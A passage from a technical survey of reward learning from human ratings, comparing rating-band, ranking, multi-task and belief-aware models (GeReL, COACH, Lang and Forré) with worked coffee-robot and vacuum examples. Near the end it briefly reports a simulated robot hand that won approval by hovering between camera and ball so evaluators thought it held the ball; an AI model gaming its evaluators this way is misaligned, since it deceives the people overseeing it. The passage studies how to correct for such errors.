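| 30 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

White and colleagues present $\kappa$ as the noisiness of the rater's labels. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025) presents it as the rater's confidence. Researchers choose it by hand. Rose and colleagues recommend a value near 1 because it often worked well in their simulations, while *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* uses 30. With $\kappa = 1$ and three grades that cover equal ranges of return, a rater would give the worst segment the lowest grade only 43% of the time. Few people are that erratic, so $\kappa$ is better understood as a training setting than as a description of the rater.

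The program trains the reward function by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum \log Q_y(\tau)$, which is small when the grades people actually gave have high predicted probabilities. This loss has a side effect. If $m_i$ is the midpoint of band $i$, the exponent expands to

$$-\kappa \tilde G^2 + 2\kappa m_i \tilde G - \kappa B_i B_{i+1}.$$

The first term is the same for every grade and cancels out of the probability, which leaves

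$$\frac{\partial \log Q_i}{\partial \tilde G} = 2\kappa \Big(m_i - \sum_j Q_j m_j\Big).$$

So training moves the return of a segment with grade $i$ until the average of the grades' midpoints, weighted by their predicted probabilities, equals $m_i$. For a middle grade, this usually happens near its own midpoint, provided $\kappa$ is not too small. The lowest grade has the lowest midpoint, so the average always exceeds it and training pushes the return down to 0. Similarly, training pushes the return of a segment with the highest grade up to 1. With three grades of equal width and $\kappa = 10$, the lowest grade has a predicted probability of 0.75 at its midpoint and 0.90 at a return of 0. Only the middle grades are pulled towards their midpoints, although White and colleagues, and later Kharyal and colleagues, describe this pull as applying to every grade.

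Either way, the loss draws all segments with the same grade towards a single value, so a segment that barely earned "good" ends up with a value close to that of a superb one. With only two grades, training pushes every segment's value towards 0 or 1. White and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not try to separate segments within a grade, and suggest refining the result with comparisons.

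The flattening is worst when each segment has one grade and the network can fit each segment separately. If a person grades many similar segments inconsistently, the mixture of grades helps the model estimate their returns. In the example above, a mixture of 20% poor, 60% fair and 20% good fits a return of 0.5, and a mixture of fair and good in equal shares, with an occasional poor, fits a return at the ⅔ boundary. Random errors therefore provide information about the size of the return, as they do in comparisons, but only if people err in the way the formula describes.

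Rose and colleagues also tried replacing the exponent with $-\kappa(\tilde G - m_i)^2$, which uses the squared distance from the midpoint. The two formulas give identical probabilities when all bands are equally wide. Otherwise, the original formula gives wider bands an extra boost, so the most probable grade is still the one whose band contains the return. The squared-distance formula lacks this boost. For example, if two grades cover a scale from 0 to 1 with a boundary at 0.6, their midpoints are 0.3 and 0.8, so the formula switches to the higher grade at 0.55 instead of 0.6.

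*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) summarizes ordinal regression, an older statistical method for ordered grades. The method gives each item a hidden score and divides the line of scores with thresholds. The probability of a grade no higher than $i$ is then $F(B_{i+1} - \text{score})$, where $F$ is usually the logistic or the normal cumulative curve. This model also keeps the grades in order without requiring equal steps between them. Its scores have no natural limits, whereas White and colleagues force theirs to run from 0 to 1. This makes their scale sensitive to extremes. If the vacuum falls down the stairs once, that run becomes the new 0 and the ordinary runs all end up close together near 1.

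### Using only the order of the grades

Kharyal and colleagues dispense with the boundaries altogether. Their method, R4, repeats a short procedure. It draws one trajectory from each grade, predicts their returns, ranks the returns from 0 upwards, and penalizes the squared difference between each rank and the grade:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(\hat{\text{rank}}(\tau_i) - \text{grade}(\tau_i)\big)^2.$$

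In the paper's example, three trajectories have grades 1, 2 and 0, but their predicted returns put them at ranks 0, 2 and 1. The loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3$. Training lowers the loss by raising the predicted return of the first trajectory relative to the third. Swapping the best and the worst would give a loss of $(4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 8/3$, so larger ranking errors increase the loss more.

Exact ranks are awkward to train on because small changes in the returns can leave them unchanged. For example, returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have ranks 1, 0 and 2, and changing any of the returns slightly gives the same ranks, which provides the optimizer with no information about which direction is an improvement. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually with the returns. In the paper's illustration, the soft ranks are 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. A setting controls how smooth they are, and more smoothing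 makes them less accurate.

Every draw includes one trajectory from each grade, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. This prevents a large number of poor early attempts from dominating the training. But if a rater uses a grade only once, that trajectory appears in every draw, so a rating error there does far more damage than one in a common grade.

Kharyal and colleagues prove two main results about this loss. Both assume that the rater makes no errors, that each grade covers its own range of true returns, that the learner can represent the true reward function, and that the ranks are exact. First, the true reward function always minimizes R4's loss, but does not always minimize the loss of White and colleagues (Proposition 1). Second, a reward function minimizes R4's loss if and only if it gives a higher return to the better-graded trajectory in every pair with different grades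 (Theorem 1). No other loss could narrow down the candidate reward functions further without extra assumptions.

The household's three grades (A and B good, D fair, C poor) are consistent with any penalty between 3⅓ and 8 minutes per scratch, so R4's loss is zero throughout that range. Proposition 1 guarantees only that the true penalty, 5 minutes, is among the solutions. A penalty of 3.5 minutes is also a solution, and a vacuum that learned it would prefer run B to run A, scratching the furniture to save four minutes. The learned penalty depends on where training starts and how the network is built.

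The loss of White and colleagues does single out a price. With $\kappa = 10$ and boundaries matched to the household's grades, it is lowest at about 4.2, where A and B are nearly tied. Because of the flattening, this minimum misses the true value even though the grades contain no errors. Plain regression on the grades as 0, 1 and 2 gives about 4.5. R4 avoids favouring a wrong answer by leaving the choice open. It guarantees the order of the returns between grades, but not their size or their order within a grade.

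Theorem 1 depends on error-free grades. If the household mistakenly grades A fair and D good, no penalty can reproduce the order, because D is A with four extra minutes. The set of reward functions in the theorem is then empty. Kharyal and colleagues analyse such errors in an appendix, which shows that the loss tends to fit the average grade. It can still recover the right order if better trajectories get higher grades on average.

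A further theorem relaxes the assumption of exact ranks but keeps the assumption about errors. It allows the soft ranks to differ from the exact ones by up to 0.45 with three grades and up to 0.31 with ten. The soft ranks in the paper's illustration differ by as much as 0.7. The paper also reports settings at which the soft ranks are exact for most lists. However, ranks that stay exact when their inputs change slightly provide no gradient for the optimizer, so the setting that best satisfies the theorem may not be the most useful for training.

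### Labels, numbers or both

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* is only partly right to object that White and colleagues treat grades as unrelated labels. Their loss uses only the probability of the grade the rater gave, but that probability depends on where the predicted return falls on an ordered scale. In the example with three equal grades and $\kappa = 10$, the loss for a segment rated good is 1.6 if the learner places it in the middle of the fair band and 4.7 if it places it in the middle of the poor band.

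The objection applies better to the model that Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*. They describe a whole trajectory by features $\phi(\tau)$ and give each of the $K$ grades its own weights:

$$P(y = i \mid \tau) = \frac{\exp(w_i \cdot \phi(\tau))}{\sum_{j=0}^{K-1} \exp(w_j \cdot \phi(\tau))}.$$

The model predicts grades as unordered categories, so it does not assume that grade 3 lies between 2 and 4. It then defines the reward of a trajectory as its expected grade, $\sum_i i\,P(y = i \mid \tau)$, which makes the strong assumption that the grades are ordered and evenly spaced. With this reward, the robot maximizes its average grade and gains nothing from improving a run that is already certain to get the top grade.

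Elahi and colleagues prove that the robot's regret, its total shortfall compared with the best policy, grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof needs a small repair because it requires a matrix to be invertible. The matrix never is, since adding the same vector to every $w_i$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and ratings therefore can't determine the weights themselves. Fixing one grade's weights at zero removes this particular obstacle.

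The multi-task method combines classification with regression. It keeps the loss of White and colleagues, $L_{\text{class}}$, and adds a squared error, $L_{\text{reg}}$, between the predicted return and a target computed from the grade:

$$\text{target} = \log\Big(1 + \alpha \sum_t y\Big).$$

The sum counts the segment's grade once for every step. With the paper's value of $\alpha = 0.5$ and a segment of 50 steps, grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 have targets of 0, 3.26, 3.93 and 4.33. The gap between the two lowest grades is nearly five times the next one. The paper justifies the logarithm as a way to keep training stable, since early attempts are mostly poor, but offers no evidence that people space their grades this way. With longer segments, the lowest gap is even larger relative to the others.

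The two losses then enter a single formula with learned weights:

$$L = \frac{L_{\text{class}}}{2\lambda_1^2} + \log \lambda_1 + \frac{L_{\text{reg}}}{2\lambda_2^2} + \log \lambda_2.$$

The paper interprets each $\lambda$ as uncertainty about one way of reading the ratings. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the best value of $\lambda^2$ is the corresponding loss. The smaller loss therefore gets the larger weight, and the learner in effect minimizes the product of the two losses. A loss can be small because it describes the rater well or because it is easy to fit. The method did better than classification alone in simulations, which supports it as a training technique more than as an account of how people rate.

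*Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reward model of White and colleagues unchanged, but also uses the ratings to push the policy away from behaviour that people rated poorly.

### How the assumptions compare

| Model | What the scale means | What errors it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Regression (Metz and colleagues) | Equal steps in score are equal steps in return | Errors that average out |
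| Gaussian process (Daniel and colleagues) | Scores are numbers that vary smoothly with the features | Normal errors with mean zero and an estimated variance |
| Bands (White and colleagues) | Ordered grades, with boundaries set by how often the rater uses each | Mostly confusion between neighbouring grades, with $\kappa$ set by hand |
| Separate weights (Elahi and colleagues) | Unordered labels, then evenly spaced numbers | Random choice of grade, with probabilities that depend on the features |
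| R4 (Kharyal and colleagues) | Order only | None in the main guarantees |
| Multi-task (*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*) | Ordered bands and a fixed logarithmic spacing | A mixture of grade confusion and normal errors |

R4 assumes the least about the rating scale, which may be enough if the robot only has to pick the best of several predictable runs. Weighing uncertain outcomes requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, and therefore a stronger assumption about the scale.

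Real rating errors may not fit any row of the table. In *ROIAL* (2020), people walking in a powered exoskeleton graded and compared different gaits. The paper lists the high noise in their grades as a limitation and suggests that the noise may depend on their previous experience and the order in which they tried the gaits. For example, a person whose first few gaits are very bad may grade the next one generously. R4 partly allows for such shifts by letting raters add or merge grades as they go, but its formula, like the others, has no term for what the rater saw earlier.

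### The missing beliefs

None of these formulas includes the rater's beliefs about the dynamics, so they all imply that two people who want the same things but disagree about what the vacuum can do will give the same run the same rating, apart from random error.

When the papers discuss dynamics, they consider only what the learner knows about them. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* points out that the learner can estimate the reward without distortion even if it doesn't know the dynamics, because the recording shows which states and actions occurred. Elahi and colleagues assume that the program knows the true dynamics and can plan with them. Neither the recording nor the program's knowledge helps if the rater is mistaken about the dynamics.

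If a user rates a run 4 instead of 8 because of a false belief about the slippery living room, the mistake ends up in the learned reward function under all three models. Regression lowers the run's predicted return by up to four points, the model of White and colleagues moves the run to a lower band, and R4 places it below runs it should rank above.

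## Models in which a rating depends on what the rater believes the robot can do

Gong and Zhang's GeReL includes the rater's beliefs about the robot in its formula for ratings. It assumes that people judge a robot against the behaviour they expected from it, which depends on both what they want and what they think the robot can do. GeReL is given only the robot's true dynamics and estimates the rater's preferences and beliefs from the ratings.

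### Rating a run against an imagined policy

In this model, the rater begins by imagining the best policy for the robot. The reward is again a weighted sum of known features. The rater works out how much reward each action would eventually bring if the robot followed the believed dynamics $\tilde T$, and these values give a softmax policy $\tilde\pi$. The rater then considers how probable the robot's actual actions were under that policy. For a run of $n$ actions, the predicted rating is

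$$\hat y(\tau) = y_{\max} \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} \tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/n},$$

where $y_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. The rating the person actually gives is this number plus normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a variance that the researchers set in advance.

The $n$th root of the product is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which keeps long runs from scoring badly just because they are long. If the rater gave each of twenty actions a probability of 0.9, the predicted rating would be 4.5 out of 5, whereas the plain product would give 0.6. If one of the twenty actions instead had a probability of 0.01, the rating would drop to 3.6. In a run of two actions, one such action would lower it to 0.5.

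### An umbrella in the rain

Gong and Zhang tried GeReL on people's ratings of a robot that fetches coffee. A simplified version of that task, with invented numbers, shows what the formula does.

A robot is carrying coffee in the rain. With an umbrella it stays dry but may spill the coffee, and without one it gets wet but spills nothing. A spill lowers the user's utility by 4, and a wet robot lowers it by 2. The true chance of a spill with the umbrella is 0.1, but the user believes it is 0.6. The robot takes the umbrella.

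Write $c$ for the cost of getting wet and $b$ for the believed chance of a spill. Treating the trip as a single choice, the user values the umbrella at $-4b$ and going without it at $-c$, so the imagined policy takes the umbrella with probability

$$\tilde\pi(\text{umbrella}) = \frac{e^{-4b}}{e^{-4b} + e^{-c}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c - 4b)}}.$$

With a correct belief, the umbrella would be worth −0.4, compared with −2 for going without, so the probability would be 0.83 and the rating 4.2 out of 5. With the false belief, the umbrella is worth −2.4, so the probability falls to 0.40 and the rating to 2.0.

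Suppose a learner knows that the penalty for a spill is 4 but makes the matched-dynamics assumption. It sets $b$ to 0.1 and looks for a $c$ that produces a rating of 2.0. The exponent has to satisfy $c - 0.4 = -0.4$, so the learner concludes that the user does not mind the robot getting wet at all. If the user believed the spill chance was 0.8, the rating would be 1.2 and the inferred penalty −0.8, so the learner would conclude that the user likes the robot getting wet. A robot trained on that reward would leave the umbrella behind on every rainy trip, even when it had nothing to spill.

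*What Do You Want Me To Do?* (Gong, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a waterproof robot delivers packages on a campus. A user who thinks rain will damage the robot prefers that it take covered paths when it rains. If the learner concludes that covered paths are desirable in themselves, the robot will make the same detours in sunshine.

### Many beliefs fit one rating

GeReL does not assume that $b$ is 0.1, which allows the right answer but also many wrong ones. The rating depends only on $c - 4b$, so every pair of $b$ and $c$ with $c - 4b = -0.4$ predicts the same rating of 2.0. Collecting that rating a thousand times would not distinguish these pairs, but a rating from a trip in the rain without coffee does, because it doesn't depend on beliefs about spilling. On such a trip, taking the umbrella is worth 0 and going without is worth $-c$. The last column shows the rating that each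 pair predicts for taking the umbrella on this trip.

| Cost of getting wet | Believed spill chance | Rating with coffee | Rating without coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.0 | 4.8 |

A rating of 4.4 for the second trip suggests a cost of 2, and the first rating then gives a belief of 0.6. This inference works only if the user has no other false belief that affects the ratings, such as thinking that the umbrella leaks.

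If the learner also doesn't know the penalty for a spill, it can infer from the two trips only the product of that penalty and the user's believed chance of a spill, which is 2.4. The user might believe that the chance is 0.6 with a penalty of 4, or 0.3 with a penalty of 8. To tell these apart, the learner needs a choice in which nobody disagrees about the chance of a spill. For example, the robot could either hold the cup upright or deliberately pour the coffee away. Holding it upright would earn a rating of 4.9 if the penalty is 4 and 5.0 if it is 8, so the user would have to be accurate to a tenth of a point. The formula flattens out near the top and bottom of the scale, so ratings there convey little about the size of the penalty.

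Reddy and colleagues solved the corresponding problem for demonstrations by first estimating people's beliefs on tasks with known rewards. GeReL does not require such tasks, but without them it depends on the rated runs being varied enough. It generates these runs at random instead of looking for ones that would separate what raters want from what they believe.

### How GeReL searches for an answer

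GeReL uses Bayesian inference to combine the ratings with a prior, a probability distribution that represents assumptions about the unknowns before any data is observed. The prior on the reward weights is Gaussian. The rater's unknown beliefs are a list of next-state probabilities for each state and action. Each list has a Dirichlet prior, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one.

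The parameters of a Dirichlet distribution work like counts from imaginary earlier trips. With 1 for spilling and 9 for not spilling, the average spill chance is 0.1, as if the learner had evidence from ten trips. With 100 and 900, the average is the same, but changing it takes much more evidence.

Bayes' rule gives a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each combination of reward and belief is after the ratings. Computing it exactly is impractical, because predicting the ratings for any one combination requires working out a policy, and there are infinitely many combinations. Gong and Zhang therefore use variational inference. They choose a simpler distribution $q$, made of a Gaussian for the weights $w$ and Dirichlet distributions for the beliefs $\Theta$, and adjust it to be as close to the posterior as possible. This amounts to maximizing

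$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(\text{ratings} \mid w, \Theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\Theta) \,\|\, p(\Theta)\big).$$

The first term is large when the combinations that $q$ favours predict the ratings well. The other two are penalties for moving away from the priors, where KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The algorithm repeats these steps:

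1. Draw a number of candidate combinations of reward weights and beliefs from $q$.
2. For each candidate, work out the policy that the rater would expect and predict every rating.
3. Score the candidate by how well it predicts the actual ratings and how plausible it is under the priors, relative to how probable it already is under $q$.
4. Change the mean of the Gaussian and the counts of the Dirichlet distributions to make high-scoring candidates more probable.

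Each round uses only a few random candidates, so the direction of the change in step 4 is noisy. Gong and Zhang reduce the noise with a control variate, a correction that makes the direction vary less without changing its average. The algorithm stops when the estimates stabilize or after a maximum number of rounds.

Two simplifications in $q$ matter for the umbrella problem. First, $q$ treats the reward weights and the beliefs as independent, although after a rating of 2.0 a higher spill chance has to go with a higher cost of getting wet. Second, Gong and Zhang fix the spread of the Gaussian in advance and estimate only its mean. As a result, $q$ cannot represent the whole line of answers that fit the ratings. It covers only one region of the line, and its uncertainty about the reward weights is the same as it would be if the ratings had determined them.

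The priors then determine where on the line the estimate falls. Suppose the prior on the penalty for getting wet has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the prior on the spill belief is uniform. Given only the rating of the trip with coffee, the most probable combination is a penalty of 1 and a belief of 0.35, because the prior on the penalty is highest at 1. The user's actual combination, a penalty of 2 and a belief of 0.6, fits the rating equally well.

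The problem grows with the number of states. Gong and Zhang's simulated grid had 49 states and four actions, so the learner had to estimate 196 lists of probabilities, one for each action in each state. GeReL recovered the pattern of rewards in this grid from ratings based on false beliefs.

Gong later developed PrefBias, a version for comparisons that replaces these lists with neural networks. One of its priors centres the person's beliefs on the robot's true dynamics, which the program estimates from experience. This is a reasonable way to choose among many explanations, since people's beliefs may well be distorted versions of the truth. But in the umbrella example, a strong prior of this kind pulls $b$ towards 0.1 and therefore $c$ towards 0, which is the mistake the method was meant to avoid.

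PrefBias can also select which pairs to ask the rater about. One of its selection rules picks the pairs for which the true and the believed dynamics predict the most different answers. These questions show where the rater's beliefs matter, but the rule would give its lowest priority to the trip without coffee, which isolates the penalty for getting wet, because both dynamics predict the same answer there.

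### The impossibility argument and the reply

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes a more general objection to inferring wants and errors together, though its argument concerns behaviour rather than ratings. It defines a planner as any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A person's planner includes all of their biases, limitations and false beliefs. An observer sees at most the resulting policy and has to work out both the planner and the reward from it.

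Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. A person's behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, and observing the person in more environments does not necessarily help. Whatever policy a robot follows, its shortfall in reward is at least half the worst possible shortfall under some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour.

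Preferring simple explanations of a person's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. For example, the person may want nothing and act this way regardless, or they may want, at each moment, exactly the action they take. Either explanation requires only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A realistic explanation also has to specify which biases the person has and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer, although they present this part as a conjecture.

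Preferring the simplest explanation also doesn't settle whether a person likes or dislikes something. Someone who competently pursues a goal behaves just like someone who wants the opposite and always chooses the action they consider worst. The second explanation only reverses the signs of the reward and the planner, so the program that describes it is barely longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which no amount of observation can supply.

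In their reply, Gong and Zhang separate the rater's reward function $R$ and beliefs $M$ from the process $C$ that turns them into ratings $\Gamma$:

$$C(R, M) = \Gamma.$$

If $C$ can be anything, then any reward function fits the observed ratings, because some $C$ will map it to them. They argue that this freedom causes the impossibility result, and GeReL does not have it, because its rating formula fixes $C$. The umbrella example supports this argument. With the formula fixed and a known spill cost of 4, a rating of 2.0 rules out a wetness cost of 10, since even a user who was certain of a spill could have a wetness cost of at most 3.6.

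Fixing $C$ narrows the possibilities, but it doesn't make the answer unique. The same rating is still consistent with a slight liking for wetness, and Gong and Zhang concede that the non-identifiability remains. They note that estimating the dynamics as well makes it worse, and that their priors are one way to choose an answer.

The reply also depends on $C$ being right. Suppose a user knows the true spill chance of 0.1 and has a wetness cost of 2, but gives every trip 60% of the rating the formula predicts, and so never more than 3 out of 5. The trip with coffee gets 2.5 and the one without gets 2.6. GeReL's formula can match both ratings exactly with a wetness cost of about 0.1 and a believed spill chance of about 0.03. The learner then greatly underestimates how much the user cares about wetness, and the error can't be detected from the fit. Gong and Zhang normalized the ratings in their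 user study, which may remove some differences in strictness. But GeReL's formula is still a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so the two papers disagree less than the reply suggests.

### A score for choices, not results

There is another reason to doubt that the formula describes real raters. It scores how well the robot's actions agree with those the rater expected, and gives no direct weight to what happened next. If the robot takes the umbrella, the predicted rating is 2.0 whether or not it spills the coffee, though most people would surely mark a robot down for spilling their coffee. On a longer trip a spill would change the later states, but the formula would still score only whether the robot's actions in those states were the expected ones.

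Dividing a GeReL rating by the top score and taking the logarithm gives the average log-probability that the rater would have chosen the same actions when demonstrating the task. The rating therefore contains the same sort of information as a demonstration by someone with a softmax policy, and has some of the same limitations. For example, it cannot be used to distinguish the household whose gains and losses from the vacuum passing the vase cancel out from the one that cares about neither, because under GeReL's formula each would give a clean pass and a collision the same rating.

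The formula also penalizes a robot for having several good options. If two routes are equally good and better than all others, the imagined policy takes each with probability at most one half, so a robot that takes either one and has no other decisions to make can score at most 2.5 out of 5. With four such routes, the limit is 1.25.

The model also assumes that a user's beliefs stay fixed, even though every run is evidence about what the robot can do. A user who watches ten umbrella trips without a spill will probably stop believing that the chance of a spill is 0.6. Gong and Zhang showed people only a few runs to limit such learning, but people who own a robot vacuum see it run for years.

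PrefBias does take outcomes into account. It assumes that the appeal of a trajectory depends on both its rewards and its believed probability:

$$\text{appeal}(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\Big) \prod_t \tilde T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The probability that a person chooses one trajectory over another is the first trajectory's appeal divided by the sum of both appeals. Both a spill and anything the person considers unlikely now reduce a trajectory's appeal. If a user believes the chance of a spill is 0.6, the model multiplies the appeal of a successful umbrella trip by 0.4, which is equivalent to adding 0.92 to its cost. For a user who knows the true chance, the factor is 0.9 and the added cost is only 0.11. In practice, people might instead give a robot a higher rating when it does better than they expected.

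### Judging a robot by its usual behaviour

People may also judge a robot against what it normally does instead of the best they think it could do. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. In its first two attempts, it walked straight through those cells, avoided them by a slow route, or took the best route, depending on the participant's group. In the third attempt, every dog took the slow route. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

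Every rater saw the same first step in the third attempt, but the average rating was 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had already been taking the slow route, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route. These were ratings of single steps, but a score for a whole run could depend on earlier runs in the same way. A learner that treats such scores as returns would infer different rewards for the same step.

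MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the advantage, the difference between the value of an action and the average value of what the robot would normally do:

$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Here $\pi$ is the robot's current policy, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then following $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ throughout. Suppose the coffee robot takes the umbrella on one rainy trip in ten. For a user who knows the true spill chance, $V^\pi$ is −1.84, so taking the umbrella has an advantage of 1.44. Once the robot takes it nine times out of ten, the advantage falls to 0.16. The user therefore praises good behaviour less as it becomes more common, although their reward function is the same. If a user believes the spill chance is 0.6, taking the umbrella has an advantage of −0.36 when the robot takes it one time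 in ten, so false beliefs about the dynamics affect this kind of feedback too.

Their learning algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback $f$ in place of an estimated advantage and changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Actions with positive feedback become more probable, and those with negative feedback less so. If the feedback really equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum. But COACH, like TAMER, does not infer a reward function that another robot could reuse.

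The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes models like this one as policy-dependent. GeReL's rating formula is policy-independent, because the rater compares the robot with an imagined best policy that stays the same however the robot has behaved. The dog experiment is strong evidence against policy-independent ratings, but its results don't fit the advantage formula exactly either. When a dog had always taken the slow route, another step along it should have had an advantage of zero, yet participants rated that step clearly negative. They may have compared the dog both with its own past behavior and with what they wanted from it.

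An advantage also depends on the robot's policy, which the rater cannot see. As MacGlashan and colleagues note, raters have to estimate the policy from the robot's actions, so a rater who has watched only a few unlucky trips may praise or punish the wrong things.

### Beliefs about what the robot will do next

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to comparisons in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. They replace the robot's current policy with the policy the rater imagines it will follow after training. In their example, a car can drive along the edge of a cliff or take a longer, safer road. A short recording may show it driving the cliff road flawlessly, but whether that road was a good choice depends on how well the car will drive after the recording ends and whether it can repeat the performance.

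An earlier model, from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, assumes that people judge each action against optimal behaviour. Dandekar and colleagues' version uses the advantage under the imagined policy $\pi_b$:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\alpha \sum_{\tau_1} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t, a_t)}}{e^{\alpha \sum_{\tau_1} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t, a_t)} + e^{\alpha \sum_{\tau_2} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t, a_t)}}.$$

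A larger $\alpha$ now means more consistent answers. Even if two people value time and safety equally, the one who expects an excellent driver will tend to choose the cliff road, and the one who expects a clumsy driver will tend to choose the long road. In Dandekar and colleagues' human study, showing people videos of good or bad driving shifted their comparisons.

GeReL tries to correct for false beliefs after people have given their ratings, whereas Dandekar and colleagues ask what people should believe when they answer. For a fixed set of pairs to compare, they define an ideal belief as one that leads people to give answers that teach the robot the best policy it can actually learn. Assuming optimal behaviour is ideal if the robot can learn any policy and receives unlimited error-free answers. But if its motors are unreliable, answers that assume flawless driving may teach it to drive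 along a cliff and fall off. The researchers treat the ideal belief as a theoretical reference point and do not propose to compute it.

They then bound the cost of having a different belief. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the ideal and the actual belief about the value of one action in one state. If $J$ is expected return, then

$$J(\text{policy from actual belief}) \ge J(\text{policy from ideal belief}) - \frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma}.$$

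The proof assumes that raters compare single steps and answer without error, that the policy has a separate entry for each state, and that training produces a deterministic policy consistent with every answer. A rater's false belief can make the robot switch to a worse action only if it changes the gap between two values by more than the true gap, so each switch loses at most $\delta$. In the worst case the robot takes such an action at every step, and the discounted losses add up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

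In the umbrella example, the false belief changes the value of the umbrella from −0.4 to −2.4, so $\delta$ is 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound allows a loss of up to 20. A tighter version in the paper's appendix weights each disagreement by how often the robot visits the state where it occurs. If the choice arises once, at the start of each trip, that version limits the loss to 2. The actual loss is 1.6, because the robot goes without the umbrella and receives a reward of −2 instead of an expected −0.4.

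The bound depends on how $\delta$ is measured. When several beliefs are ideal, Dandekar and colleagues' definition measures $\delta$ from the nearest one. In this example, any believed spill chance below 0.5 leads to the right choice, so the nearest ideal belief to 0.6 is just under 0.5, and $\delta$ is about 0.4. The loss of 1.6 would then exceed the sharper bound. The proof works if the ideal belief consists of the accurate values, as the paper describes it elsewhere.

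Another extension allows for errors in people's answers by adding a term to the bound for how much the actions in that state differ in value. The bound does not cover neural networks, where a wrong answer about one state can change behaviour in others. It also limits only the return that the robot loses, not the error in an inferred reward function. A robot that wrongly learned that its user likes it to be wet could lose little return in one building and far more in the next.

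### Beliefs about what has already happened

Raters can be wrong about what the robot did, as well as about what it could have done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites a simulated robot hand that earned approval by hovering between the camera and a ball, because some evaluators thought it was holding the ball. If the learning algorithm had a model of the evaluators' beliefs, it could attribute their approval to grasping, which is what they wanted.

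Lang and Forré describe each trajectory by the true strengths of its features, $\lambda(\tau)$, and by the strengths that the person believes it has, $\varepsilon(\tau)$. With reward weights $r$, the true return and the rating are

$$G(\tau) = \lambda(\tau) \cdot r, \qquad y(\tau) = \varepsilon(\tau) \cdot r.$$

Their main theory assumes that the person can report $y$ exactly and that the learner knows $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$. Only the weights are unknown, so the learner infers them by solving linear equations.

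The household whose vacuum scratches the furniture shows the benefit of modeling what the rater noticed. The learner has to find that one scratch is as bad as 5 extra minutes. Suppose run B took six minutes and left one scratch behind the sofa, which the household missed, so it reports −6. From this report alone, a learner that counts the scratch infers that scratches don't matter. If it also has an accurate report of −19 for run C, which took four minutes and left three visible scratches, a least-squares fit to both reports gives 4.5 minutes per scratch. A learner that accounts for the missed scratch treats run B as a clean six-minute run and gets exactly 5 from run C.

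Without run C, even that learner could not determine the penalty for a scratch. Lang and Forré prove that the remaining ambiguity comes from changes to the weights that would alter some true return but no rating. This ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible trajectory are weighted sums of the features that people believed they saw in the rated trajectories. The learner can therefore still infer the reward when people misjudge some runs, if it has an accurate model of their mistakes and the ratings of other runs supply the missing information.

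Knowing $\varepsilon$ exactly is unrealistic, so Lang and Forré let the learner use a broader model of the person's beliefs, provided that this model can reproduce every combination of returns and ratings that the true model could. The learner still recovers the correct returns if the broader model leaves no ambiguity, but a broader model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. GeReL has a similar trade-off, since fixing the spill chance at 0.1 gives one wrong answer, while allowing any spill chance includes the right answer among many others. Lang and Forré suggest building the broader model from the internal features of large pretrained AI models, but their paper is theoretical and does not test the idea on human raters.

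## How random and systematic rating errors change the inferred reward

If a learner doesn't accurately model the rater's mistakes, those mistakes change the reward function it infers. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, simple algebra gives the effect of each mistake on each weight.

### Error in a linear reward

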